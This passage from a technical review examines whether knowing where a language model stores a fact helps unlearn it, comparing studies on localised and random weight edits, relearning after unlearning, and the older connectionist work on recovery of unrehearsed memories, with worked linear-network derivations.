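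Single-purpose neurons make specific removal possible. If the 200 neurons do nothing else, someone who finds them all can remove the whole concept without affecting the other four. If the neurons are polysemantic, removing them would damage other concepts too, even if the list of neurons were perfect. So if Cammarata's 90% holds up, ablation can be more specific, but someone would still have to find just as many neurons.

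A neuron's single function may not match the concept that a researcher wants to remove, either. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a late layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that adds the token "John" both when the subject is a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from the texts that activate it, but its output has one function, which two unrelated facts share. Switching it off might damage both facts, but it stores neither of them, because something else in the network must connect each subject with John.

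This suggests another explanation for the collateral damage in Chang and colleagues' experiment. A 48-token passage contains many words and ideas that also appear in other passages. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, removing those behind one mailing address would impair recall of other addresses, because they share features such as the pattern of street, city and postcode. Shared single-purpose neurons could therefore explain the losses among related texts. Superposition would predict losses among unrelated texts too, but an average over all the other passages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

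A broad category such as location names could be spread across many neurons for the same reason. A model might have one neuron for Delhi, another for the Hague and hundreds more for other places, each responding to only one place. Removing 20 of these neurons would make the model lose those 20 places but keep the rest of the category.

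## Erasing facts from the right weights and from random weights

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps someone change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, could complete correctly, and located each one by causal tracing, which works much like Elhelo and colleagues' sufficiency test. Researchers scramble the subject of a question, then copy in the outputs that a few adjacent feed-forward layers produced for the intact question. Those layers score higher the more this restores the probability of the right answer.

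Hase and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of a single layer, to make the model give a false answer. The edits worked no better in layers with high tracing scores. In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing score and success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to only 94.8%.

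These figures exaggerate the result because ROME's success rate varied little between layers, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. It averaged 99% in layer 6 and over 96% in every other layer tested except the last. But the result also held for other editing methods, for which the choice of layer explained less of the variation. Across all combinations of method and task, tracing scores explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained. They were of little use even for erasing a fact rather than replacing it.

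Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries a fact while it answers, not where to change the weights.

### Erasing a fact and cancelling it

The formula for a feed-forward layer shows how an edit in the wrong place can work. Suppose training adds a fact by changing the value vectors of a set $T$ of neurons, each by $\Delta v_i$. On an input with activations $h_i$, this changes the layer's output by

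$$d=\sum_{i\in T}h_i\,\Delta v_i .$$

Subtracting each $\Delta v_i$ again would erase the fact where training wrote it. But one could also leave $T$ alone and change the value vectors of a different set of neurons, $R$, by amounts $\Delta w_j$ such that

$$\sum_{j\in R}h_j\,\Delta w_j=-d .$$

The second change cancels the first, so later layers receive the same vector as if the model had never learned the fact. A single active neuron in $R$ is enough to do this for one input. Doing it for $n$ inputs requires solving $n$ equations, which always have an exact solution if $R$ contains $n$ neurons whose activations across those inputs are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others).

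Cancelling a fact can look identical to erasing it on one question, yet the fact can return when the question is reworded. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2 on a question about Ireland's capital, and training has changed its value vector to add 3 points to the score for "Dublin" per unit of activation, or 6 points in total. Neuron B has an activation of 1 on the same question, so changing its value vector to subtract 6 points per unit cancels the fact completely. If another wording activates A at 2 but B at only 0.2, the score for "Dublin" rises by $6-1.2=4.8$ points, and most of the fact is back. Any later training that happens to undo the change to B also restores the fact, without teaching the model anything about Ireland.

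There may be many more places in a network where a later change can cancel a fact than places where training stored it.

### Facts in a known tenth of the value vectors

Lee and colleagues could compare the two directly because they chose which weights would store the facts during training. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about fictional authors. The model had to forget 400 of these pairs (the forget set) and keep the other 3,600 (the retain set).

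The researchers first trained a model on the retain set with all its weights free to change. This clean model is what perfect unlearning should produce. They then trained only a random 10% of the value vectors on the forget set, and tried to make the model unlearn that set by changing either those vectors or a different 10%.

Ten percent is a generous allowance because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model they used has about 459,000 value vectors. That left about 46,000 vectors for the facts alone, or over 100 for each question.

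The main measure was extraction strength, which is based on how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest. If it needs the first $k$ tokens of an answer with $|y|$ tokens, the extraction strength is

$$ES=1-\frac{k}{|y|}.$$

A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75. Good unlearning lowers this score on the forget set without lowering it on the retain set.

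Comparing two methods at a single stopping point can be unfair, because one may have gone further, forgetting more but also doing more damage. Lee and colleagues therefore mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions, from all original to all unlearned. They plotted forgetting ($1-ES$ on the forget set) against retention ($ES$ on the retain set) and measured the area under the curve. An area of 1 would mean the model could forget everything it should without losing anything else.

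They repeated the experiment with five random selections of vectors, two models and four unlearning objectives. WGA lowers the probability of the original answers, NPO treats them as examples to avoid, DPO trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know", and RMU pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction. The table shows the average areas.

| Objective | Llama, right vectors | Llama, random vectors | OLMo, right vectors | OLMo, random vectors |
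|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

No pair of averages differed by more than 0.007, while the standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.011 to 0.030. Lee and colleagues also tested each unlearned model against the clean one, at the point where the unlearned model's general usefulness had dropped to 95% of the original. Across both measures, the right vectors did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the random vectors in seven. Every p-value was above 0.3, so differences this large would often arise by chance.

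Five runs can't rule out a small benefit from knowing the location, but any such benefit is much smaller than the effect of changing the objective, which raised OLMo's area from 0.44 to 0.64. The right vectors and random ones also scored about the same on a second dataset of invented personal records (0.482 and 0.473).

Another test comes close to checking the cancellation equation. Lee and colleagues trained the selected vectors to make every feed-forward layer's output match the clean model's, instead of training on the model's answers. Training random vectors worked about as well as training the right ones. In the random case, the original tenth of the vectors was unchanged and still held the facts, but the other vectors largely cancelled its effect.

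They also tested three existing methods for choosing which vectors to change, this time on models that had learned all 4,000 answers with every weight free to change. They unlearned the forget set with NPO, using either the top 10% of vectors from each method or a random 10%. On Llama, the area was 0.529 with random vectors and between 0.491 and 0.525 with the three methods. On OLMo, it was 0.582 with random vectors and between 0.508 and 0.542 with the methods. Random vectors also did better in every comparison on the second measure.

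The follow-up tests were less one-sided. WAGLE, the best of the three methods on Llama, had a slightly larger area than random selection when Lee and colleagues used only the top 5% of vectors (0.526 against 0.521) or switched to RMU (0.498 against 0.493), though it still did worse on the second measure. The safer conclusion is therefore that these methods are no better than random selection, not that they are worse.

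They might do worse because the vectors most involved in the forget set are also important for the retain set. All 4,000 questions are about invented authors, so a vector that is highly active on one author may well help with the others. One of the three methods, the Activations score that Chang and colleagues also tested, ignores the retain set. The other two take it into account, so this overlap can't be the whole explanation.

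### Fact-lookup layers in ordinary models

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reached a more positive conclusion about localisation. They studied facts that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had learned in ordinary training, including which of three sports each of 1,567 athletes plays. Nobody knows exactly where models store such facts, so the researchers compared several ways of choosing which weights to change.

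Output tracing, which includes causal tracing and a faster approximation called attribution patching, selects the parts of a model that most affect its final answer. As an alternative, Guo and colleagues looked for the layers where the model retrieves the fact. They trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's activations after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply between about layers 2 and 8, so they called the feed-forward parts of these layers the fact-lookup layers. Output tracing tended to select later layers, which turn the retrieved fact into an answer.

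In one test, they trained the models to stop giving the right sport for basketball players while retaining everything else. The table shows how often the models still answered correctly.

| Weights changed | Basketball players, original question | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
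| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |

After unlearning guided by attribution patching, the models never gave the right sport on the original question but still chose it on 77% of multiple-choice questions. The edit seems to have cancelled the answer only in the original format. Changing the fact-lookup layers worked in both formats, and changing the whole model worked almost as well. Most of the difference between methods comes from how badly output-tracing methods, such as attribution patching, did.

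Random parts seem to have failed completely in Guo and colleagues' test, which would contradict Lee and colleagues, but they may have needed a higher learning rate (larger training steps). Guo and colleagues used the rate they had chosen for causal tracing, even though they found that the best rate depended strongly on which weights were changing. Lee and colleagues adjusted the rate for each selection, and with NPO their random vectors needed a rate six times as high as two of the three localisation methods did.

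For the relearning test, the researchers trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Because the retraining data contained nothing about the tested athletes, any improvement had to come from information the models still held or from guessing.

The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers. Guo and colleagues don't give a figure for random parts, but they describe random parts, random feed-forward layers, all feed-forward layers and the whole model as "competitive" with the fact-lookup layers. In this test, output tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, and the fact-lookup layers had a much smaller advantage over random parts than over the parts chosen by tracing.

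The 20% also needs to be compared with chance, because a model that retained nothing about an athlete could still guess one of three sports and be right about a third of the time. If the 20% is ordinary accuracy, it is below chance, probably because the models were still giving the wrong sports they had learned. The test would then measure both how firmly the models had learned the false answer and how much of the true one was left.

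Their other relearning tests did not distinguish between the methods. After they had changed every basketball player's sport to golf, retraining on half of the players completely restored the other half, whichever weights they had edited, as expected when all the players shared one answer. On a more varied set of facts, no model recovered more than 7%.

Guo and colleagues also used their classifiers to look for the original sport in the edited models' activations. After edits guided by output tracing, the classifiers could still identify it from some early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Editing the fact-lookup layers left the least trace. Part of this difference is inevitable, because changing a late layer can't affect the activations of earlier layers. But the result confirms that a model can stop giving an answer while still retrieving it internally, where a later mechanism could read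 it out.

### Personal data in scattered weights

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) used a retraining test on models that had learned facts in known weights. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and texts about 1,200 invented people, including their e-mail addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own mask, a random 5% of the model's weights, with no overlap between masks. Texts about a group could change only the weights in its mask, whereas ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set, so the facts to forget were in 15% of the weights eligible for masking.

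Boglioni and colleagues then tested three unlearning methods. AlphaEdit edits selected early and middle layers, MemFlex searches for the parts of the model to change, and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, can change any weight. The researchers compared these methods with an oracle that was given the true mask and could change only the weights inside it. The oracle used gradient difference, a simple objective that makes the forget set less probable and the retain set more probable.

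They measured how well each method found the mask with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the mask scores higher for change than a randomly chosen one outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported the best result for each method. The table shows the results for e-mail addresses in the smaller model. The first two columns give the percentage of tokens the model still got right, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

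| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

SimNPO erased most of the e-mail addresses and kept the retain set intact, but its changes were almost unrelated to the mask, with an AUC between 0.512 and 0.516 for every kind of data and both models. The oracle could change only weights in the mask, so its AUC of 0.915 is not a finding about localisation. Any method that changed 83% of the weights in the mask and no others would get the same score.

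The other methods' low scores are also nearly inevitable. How much training changes a weight depends on the weight's input and the error at its output, neither of which depends on whether that weight was in the mask. Unlearning by ordinary training will therefore change weights inside and outside a randomly scattered mask by similar amounts.

Methods that select whole neurons or layers can't find such a mask either. In a value vector of 2,048 weights, the forget set's masks would include about 307 weights, and between about 275 and 340 for 95% of vectors, so every neuron looks nearly the same. An AUC near 0.5 shows that these methods don't reverse the original changes weight by weight, but they might still do better at finding facts that training had concentrated in a few neurons.

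For the retraining test, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other invented people. They then asked 200 times about each of the 100 people in the forget set and counted how many had their data revealed at least once. As in Guo and colleagues' test, the retraining did not include the forgotten answers.

For e-mail addresses, the oracle leaked data from the fewest people in both models, SimNPO from the second fewest, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit from many more. Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise unlearning erases knowledge and imprecise unlearning only hides it. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle, despite an AUC near chance. In one exception, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model, although its AUC was exactly 0.500.

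The oracle's advantage over SimNPO on e-mail addresses may also involve guessing. E-mail addresses are more predictable than licence numbers, and a model with 200 attempts might sometimes construct the right address from a person's name. Boglioni and colleagues don't report results for a control model that was never trained on the addresses, which would help distinguish guesses from memories.

More importantly, they never ran the oracle's objective, gradient difference, on a random mask. The oracle differed from SimNPO in its objective, in how many weights it could change, and in where those weights were. Any of these differences could explain why it leaked less. Running gradient difference on a random 15% of the weights would separate the effect of location from the effects of the other two differences. If that model leaked as little as the oracle, knowing where the facts were would not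 explain the oracle's success.

SimNPO also badly damaged the larger model, lowering its MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5. Comparing how much the two methods leak in that model therefore partly means comparing a broken model with a working one. The oracle's result is more impressive as unlearning because it did less damage, but this doesn't show that location was the cause.

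### Why the three studies seem to disagree

Lee and colleagues found that random weights worked as well as the right ones, whereas Guo and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues report clear benefits from choosing the right place. These results seem to disagree, but each experiment lacks something that at least one of the others has.

| Study | True location known | Random weights with the same objective | Retraining test |
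|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guo and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

None of them shows whether facts are harder to relearn after being erased from the right weights than from random ones, so their results could all be correct.

These findings could be reconciled if location affects relearning but not a model's immediate answers. Models that give the same answers can differ in how easily they relearn. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) applied several unlearning methods to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned the TOFU facts. Gradient difference, NPO and Pochinkov and Schoots' pruning method all left an extraction strength of 0.12 to 0.13 on the forget set, and the resulting models were almost equally useful in general. After retraining on a mixture of the forget and retain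 sets, extraction strength rose to 0.44, 0.33 and 0.24 respectively. In a model that had never seen the forget set, it was only 0.07 after the same retraining.

Some of the pruned model's resistance may reflect general damage, since it also recovered less of its usefulness. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes a cleaner example, in which two models learned to imitate a third that lacked a capability. Both ended up with nearly the same outputs as the third, but the one that started from weights containing the capability relearned it faster than the one that started from random weights.

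Chen and colleagues also found that the choice of weights predicted relearning better than the size of the change. Models relearned less when unlearning had concentrated on weights that were more important for the forget set than for the retain set. This measure had a correlation of −0.78 with relearning, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. One likely reason is that retraining on the retain set alone can't change a weight whose input is zero on that set, so any edit to that weight remains.

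This could help explain why the right weights might resist relearning, but only if other text seldom uses those weights. Lee and colleagues chose their vectors at random, so there is no reason to expect that. Their right and random vectors might well perform equally after retraining too. Guo and colleagues' results also suggest this, because random parts held up nearly as well as the fact-lookup layers when they retrained the models. Relearning is an imperfect measure in any case, partly because recovery depends heavily on how closely the retraining text matches the forgotten text in form, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports.

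The size of the unit is a less convincing explanation. Boglioni and colleagues worked with single weights, a finer division than the whole value vectors Lee and colleagues used. But Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of complete neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised the data about equally well. Lee and colleagues tested one method on single weights and again found no benefit over random selection. That test was weak, however, because they changed 80% of the weights in both cases, and two selections of that size share about 80% of their weights.

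Differences between objectives probably matter more. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from the right location with any of their four objectives, including WGA, which resembles the forgetting half of gradient difference, but they did not test gradient difference itself. The best place to make a change also seems to depend on the objective. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) chose equally large sets of value vectors for two closely related objectives, NPO and SimNPO, according to how much each objective's own update should help. Only a quarter of the vectors in each set were also in the other (a Jaccard overlap, or shared members divided by all members, of 0.143).

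In another experiment, Qian and colleagues put 36 invented facts into known parts of a model. Their localisation score identified these parts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981. Yet the part that stored a fact was the better place to unlearn it for only 17 of the 36 facts. LoRA, a method that trains small additional weight tables alongside the original ones, was the better choice for 35. As in Hase and colleagues' experiment, one place to intervene was nearly always better, and knowing where an individual fact was stored added little. Qian and colleagues also compared ways of choosing value vectors on LACUNA's models. With gradient difference, the ranking of these methods changed considerably from one kind of personal data to another, which is another reason not to generalise from the oracle's success with e-mail addresses.

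The studies also differ in what else the right weights contained. Lee and colleagues trained the retain set into all the weights, including the tenth that later received the forget set, so changing the right vectors could damage knowledge of the retain set as much as changing random ones. In LACUNA, the forget and retain groups had separate masks, so the oracle could not alter any weight that the retain groups had changed, whereas a random 15% of the weights would include about 15% of the retain groups' weights. Knowing where facts are stored may help more when those weights don't also store facts the model should keep.

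Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) provide indirect support for this idea in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models on the same articles but varied how much the models' representations of biology overlapped with those of other subjects. Under two of three unlearning methods, the models with the least overlap lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the model with the most overlap when forgetting the same amount of biology. Under the third, the difference was smaller and less certain. Their training method may have changed other things about the models, but the result suggests that unlearning depends on how much the representations of forgotten and retained knowledge overlap, whether or not anyone knows exactly where that knowledge is stored.

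### Do injected facts resemble ordinary ones?

Lee et al. and Boglioni et al. knew where the facts were only because they had restricted training. Unrestricted training might have arranged the facts quite differently, a caveat that also applies to the sentences Chang et al. injected.

In LACUNA, models memorised clearly more personal data when training could change all the weights than when it was restricted to a mask. With masks of 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised the data well enough to be useful, and only the 5% masks worked reliably. These results suggest that unrestricted training uses weights outside any such mask. They don't show how many weights an ordinary fact needs, because each mask had to hold data about 200 people, and a random selection probably includes many weights that are poorly suited to the task.

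Lee and colleagues chose 10% partly because it allowed the model to learn about as well as unrestricted training did. They hoped this would make the results more likely to apply to ordinary models, but acknowledged that this remains unclear. Two models can perform equally well and still store facts in different places. Their models learned the forget set after everything else, with all other weights frozen, so the rest of the network could not adapt to the new facts. LACUNA is more realistic in this respect, because training on ordinary text kept changing all the weights while its models learned the personal data.

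Random placement may also remove what would make a location useful. If ordinary training puts a fact into neurons that respond to its subject and little else, changing those neurons could remove the fact with few side effects, and later training might rarely disturb the edit. A random tenth of the vectors lacks this advantage. If training does place facts this way, the failure of the right vectors to beat random ones would be weak evidence about facts learned in ordinary training.

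However, these injections did work, and so did Chang and colleagues' injections into much smaller random sets of vectors. Models can evidently store new facts in many different places, as Hase and colleagues suggested, so the place where ordinary training puts a fact may be only one of many that would have worked.

Ordinary facts are difficult to test because we have no independent record of where a network stores them. Boglioni and colleagues point out that using a localisation method to define the right weights would be circular, since other methods could then score well only by agreeing with it. Without an independent record, if a method fails to beat random weights on ordinary facts, we also cannot tell whether it missed the right weights or found them and changing them worked no better than changing any others.

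## Why retraining on some memories can restore others

Researchers can use relearning to study shared storage without knowing where training put each fact. Suppose a network has learned two sets of facts and partly forgotten both. If retraining on one set also improves the other, the two probably share weights. Guo and colleagues used this design in their retraining test with athletes, but the idea dates from the 1980s. For simple networks, one can work out exactly when relearning some memories helps the rest and when it harms them.

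### Retraining on part of 100 associations

Hinton and Sejnowski first described the effect in 1986, in *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines*. A Boltzmann machine is a network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their inputs. Hinton and Plaut (1987) then demonstrated and analysed the effect in an ordinary layered network, in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*.

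Hinton and Plaut's network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units (units between input and output) and 10 output units. It learned 100 associations, each pairing one random string of ten zeros and ones with another. After 1,300 passes through the list, it produced the correct output for every pair. They then trained it on five new random pairs for 400 passes without rehearsing the old ones. This damaged its memory of the original 100. Finally, they retrained it on 50 of the originals. In the first few passes, the other 50 improved almost as much as the retrained 50. The result held even when they retrained the network on only 10 pairs and tested it on the other 90.

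The pairs were random, so knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that each association depends on many weights, and that retraining on some associations pushes all the weights back towards their old values. They compared this to correcting blurred photographs. If a camera is out of focus, one blurred photograph of a familiar scene is enough to work out a correction, which then sharpens every other picture it took.

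The network had two weights on each connection, a slow one for long-term knowledge and a fast one that decayed towards zero. Retraining the fast weights could temporarily restore the old memories without permanently disturbing the new ones. But the recovery effect doesn't need fast weights, and the analysis is the same with one weight per connection.

### Recovery and generalisation

A network that practises 50 of the 100 pairs might get better at the other 50 even if it had never learned any of them. For example, it could learn to give middling outputs to unfamiliar inputs. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (Atkins and Murre, 1998) criticised earlier explanations for not properly separating this effect from memory. It used "recovery" for improvement that depends on the original learning and "generalisation" for improvement that would have happened without it. The improvement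 in a control network without the original learning measures generalisation, and any improvement beyond that in the retrained network is recovery.

Atkins and Murre found recovery without generalisation in networks with hidden units. They also tracked how far the weights moved back towards the values they had after the original learning. When they varied the learning conditions, the amount of recovery changed along with how far the weights moved back, as Hinton and Plaut's explanation predicts.

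Networks without hidden units behaved differently, perhaps because they have so few weights. A network with 10 inputs and no hidden units has only 10 weights per output, plus perhaps a constant term. Relearning 50 associations would determine all of them, whatever the network had known before. Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, point out that two such sets of associations can lead to similar weights even if the network never learned either of them. They therefore studied networks with at least as many weights per output as associations, where learning one set does not determine the answers to the other. They called the recovery that still occurs in these networks "free-lunch learning".

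### The effect in a linear network

The simplest case is a network with $n$ weights and no hidden units, whose output for an input $x$ is the weighted sum $w\cdot x$. Put the $n_1$ inputs of set 1 in the rows of a table $X_1$ and their correct outputs in a list $y_1$, and do the same for the $n_2$ associations of set 2. If $n_1+n_2$ is no larger than $n$, there are normally weights $w_0$ that get everything right:

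$$X_1w_0=y_1,\qquad X_2w_0=y_2 .$$

Forgetting moves the weights from $w_0$ to $w_0+d$. The squared error on set 1, which was zero, becomes

$$\|X_1(w_0+d)-y_1\|^2=\|X_1d\|^2 .$$

Now retrain the network on set 2 alone by gradient descent, the standard method of changing the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For squared error, the gradient is

$$2X_2^{\top}(X_2w-y_2),$$

which is always a weighted sum of the inputs in set 2. However many steps training takes, it can therefore change the weights only within the row space of $X_2$, meaning the set of all weighted sums of those inputs. Training stops when the error on set 2 is zero, and by then it has removed exactly the part of $d$ that lies in that space. If $P_2$ is the projection that picks out this part, the remaining displacement is $(I-P_2)d$, where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. The error on set 1 is now $\|X_1(I-P_2)d\|^2$.

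Suppose that forgetting added independent random noise to each weight, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The expected value of $\|Md\|^2$ for any table $M$ is then $s^2\|M\|_F^2$, where the squared Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The expected fall in the error on set 1 is

$$s^2\left(\|X_1\|_F^2-\|X_1(I-P_2)\|_F^2\right)=s^2\,\|X_1P_2\|_F^2 .$$

The last step uses Pythagoras's theorem, since each input in set 1 splits into a part inside the row space of $X_2$ and a part perpendicular to it. The result is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. On average, therefore, relearning set 2 cannot worsen performance on set 1, and it improves performance unless every input in set 1 is perpendicular to every input in set 2. Jupp and Stone (2008) prove an equivalent formula in *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks*.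 The same result holds for a network with several outputs, since each output has its own weights.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, set 1 has the single input $(1,0)$, and set 2 has the single input $(0.6,0.8)$. If noise moves the weights by $(1,0)$, the squared error on set 1 is 1, and relearning set 2 reduces it to 0.41. If noise moves them by $(0,1)$ instead, the error on set 1 starts at zero, and relearning set 2 raises it to 0.23. Relearning can therefore increase the error, but the increase in the second case is smaller than the reduction in the first. The two errors add up to 1 before relearning and 0.64 afterwards. This 36% fall is the square of 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the inputs.

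Retraining on one association can correct another, even when their answers are unrelated, because noise affects both through the same weights. If the output for set 2's input is too high, the output for any similar input is probably too high as well, so a correction that lowers the first will usually improve the second.

### How much comes back

For inputs of length 1 that point in random directions, the part of each input inside the row space of $X_2$ has an average squared length of $n_2/n$. The expected error on set 1 after forgetting is $s^2n_1$, and the expected fall is $s^2n_1n_2/n$, so the share recovered is

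$$\frac{n_2}{n}.$$

If a network has 100 weights, relearning 40 associations removes 40% of the expected error on the others. This is true for any amount of noise and any total number of learned associations up to 100.

Stone and Jupp checked the formula in simulations. In networks with 100 weights that relearned 50 of 100 associations, the average recovery over 1,000 runs was about a half, as predicted. It was also about a half in networks with two weights and two associations, but results varied much more between runs. With two weights, relearning one association improves the other with a probability of about 0.68. This probability approaches 1 as the network grows, if both sets of associations grow with it.

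That near-certainty applies to the total error of a large set, not to each association in it. If the 100-weight network relearns 40 associations, any one of the others still has about a 38% chance of getting worse. Jupp and Stone give an upper bound of $4/n_2$ on the chance of harm, which is 8% for 50 relearned associations. This bound cannot be right in general, because the chance is about 35% when the test covers a single association in a 100-weight network. An experiment on recovery therefore needs to test many items.

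Relearning some associations restores less of the others when a network has spare weights. Relearning 90 associations removes 90% of the error on the rest in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in a network with 1,000. With more weights, random inputs are closer to perpendicular, and the relearned ones cover less of the space. Stone and Jupp suggest that the removal of inactive connections in the brain might strengthen recovery for the same reason.

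The formula describes the state after complete relearning, whereas Hinton and Plaut were mostly interested in the first few steps. Their inputs were zeros and ones, and random inputs overlap more when none of the numbers is negative. They calculated that a small amount of retraining on one of these associations improves another by an average of 0.25 times as much as retraining on the second one directly. If direct retraining counts as 1 unit of improvement, retraining on 50 associations gives $50\times0.25=12.5$ units to an association outside the set and $1+49\times0.25=13.25$ to one inside it. The ratio is 0.94, which explains why the two groups improved at almost the same rate at first. With 10 retrained associations, the ratio is 0.77.

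The advantage fades as retraining continues, because the early steps remove the part of the displacement that the two sets share most strongly. But in the linear network, the improvement on the untested set is permanent.

### Learning something new can help too

If retraining removes noise from some of the weights, training on new material may also restore old memories. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) repeated Hinton and Plaut's set-up, but after damaging the network's memory of the 100 pairs, they trained it on five pairs it had never seen. The title is a joke about a student who practises unicycling the night before a French exam, and it relies on the implausible assumption that both skills use the same connections in the brain.

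In one experiment, training on five other new pairs damaged the memory. After one pass through the final five, performance on the original 100 had improved in 241 of 380 runs, or 63%. After five passes, it was better than before in fewer than half of the runs. In the other experiment, adding random noise to the weights damaged the memory. Performance had improved in 65% of runs after one pass, and the proportion stayed above half for all 50 passes. These figures don't measure how much performance improved.

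Harvey and Stone explain the effect geometrically. After random damage, the weights lie somewhere on a sphere around their old values. Training on a new task moves them towards a distant point. In a space with many dimensions, nearly every straight line from the sphere to that point first passes through the inside of the sphere, so the weights come closer to their old values before moving away again. Hinton suggested to them that training may also help by making the outputs less extreme, which would lower the squared error a little on everything.

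The linear network shows how new and old material differ. Replace set 2 with a new set 3, whose inputs are $X_3$ and whose correct outputs are $y_3$. Let $e=y_3-X_3w_0$ be the difference between these outputs and the ones the network would have given before it forgot anything. The expected fall in the error on set 1 becomes

$$s^2\,\|X_1P_3\|_F^2-\|X_1X_3^{+}e\|^2,$$

where $P_3$ is the projection for set 3 and $X_3^{+}e$ is the smallest change of weights that changes the outputs on set 3 by $e$. The first term is the same benefit as before. The second is the cost of forcing the network to give answers that $w_0$ would not have given, and it is zero if the material is old. Stone and Jupp prove that relearning old material is therefore at least as good on average as learning new material of the same kind. But after enough forgetting, the first term is larger than the second, and learning almost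 anything helps.

An experiment that claims recovery should therefore include a group that trains on new material. Stone, Hunkin and Hornby ran such an experiment with people in 2001. Participants learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard, had time to forget them, and then relearned some of them. Relearning these improved their memory of the other positions more than learning new positions did. Stone and Jupp describe the experiment, as does Stone (2007) in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*.

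Evidence from other human studies is mixed. Some patients with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder, improved on words that were not part of their treatment, but a study by Atkins in 2001 found no recovery. There is also an opposite effect, part-set cueing inhibition, in which seeing some items from a learned list makes it harder to recall the others. Position may matter, because people remembered a row of words better when the cue words appeared in their original places than when they appeared elsewhere. The keyboard task also kept every letter in its place. Hinton and Plaut had warned that recovery in people might be hard to see, since practising some answers makes people more likely to give them in place of others.

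### When forgetting shrinks the weights

All of these results for the linear network assume that forgetting adds random noise to the weights. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008), the same network forgets by losing a fixed fraction of every weight, and relearning set 2 then worsens performance on set 1 on average.

Let $q$ be the fraction lost, so that $d=-qw_0$. The output for every input in set 1 shrinks by the same fraction, and the squared error is $q^2\|y_1\|^2$. Relearning set 2 restores the part of $w_0$ that lies in the row space of $X_2$. Call this part $a_2=P_2w_0$. It depends only on set 2, because it is the smallest set of weights that gives set 2's correct outputs. The error on set 1 is now

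$$q^2\|y_1-X_1a_2\|^2=q^2\left(\|y_1\|^2-2\,y_1\cdot X_1a_2+\|X_1a_2\|^2\right).$$

If the correct outputs in set 1 are independent of set 2 and are as likely to be positive as negative, the middle term averages to zero. The expected error then rises by $q^2\|X_1a_2\|^2$.

The two inputs are again $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and the correct output for the second is 1. After the weights shrink by half, the network gives 0.5 for the second input. Relearning raises this to 1, and because the inputs overlap, it also raises the output for the first input by 0.3. If the correct output for the first input is 1, its output goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04. If the correct output is −1, its output goes from −0.5 to −0.2 and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.64. Averaged over these two cases, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.34.

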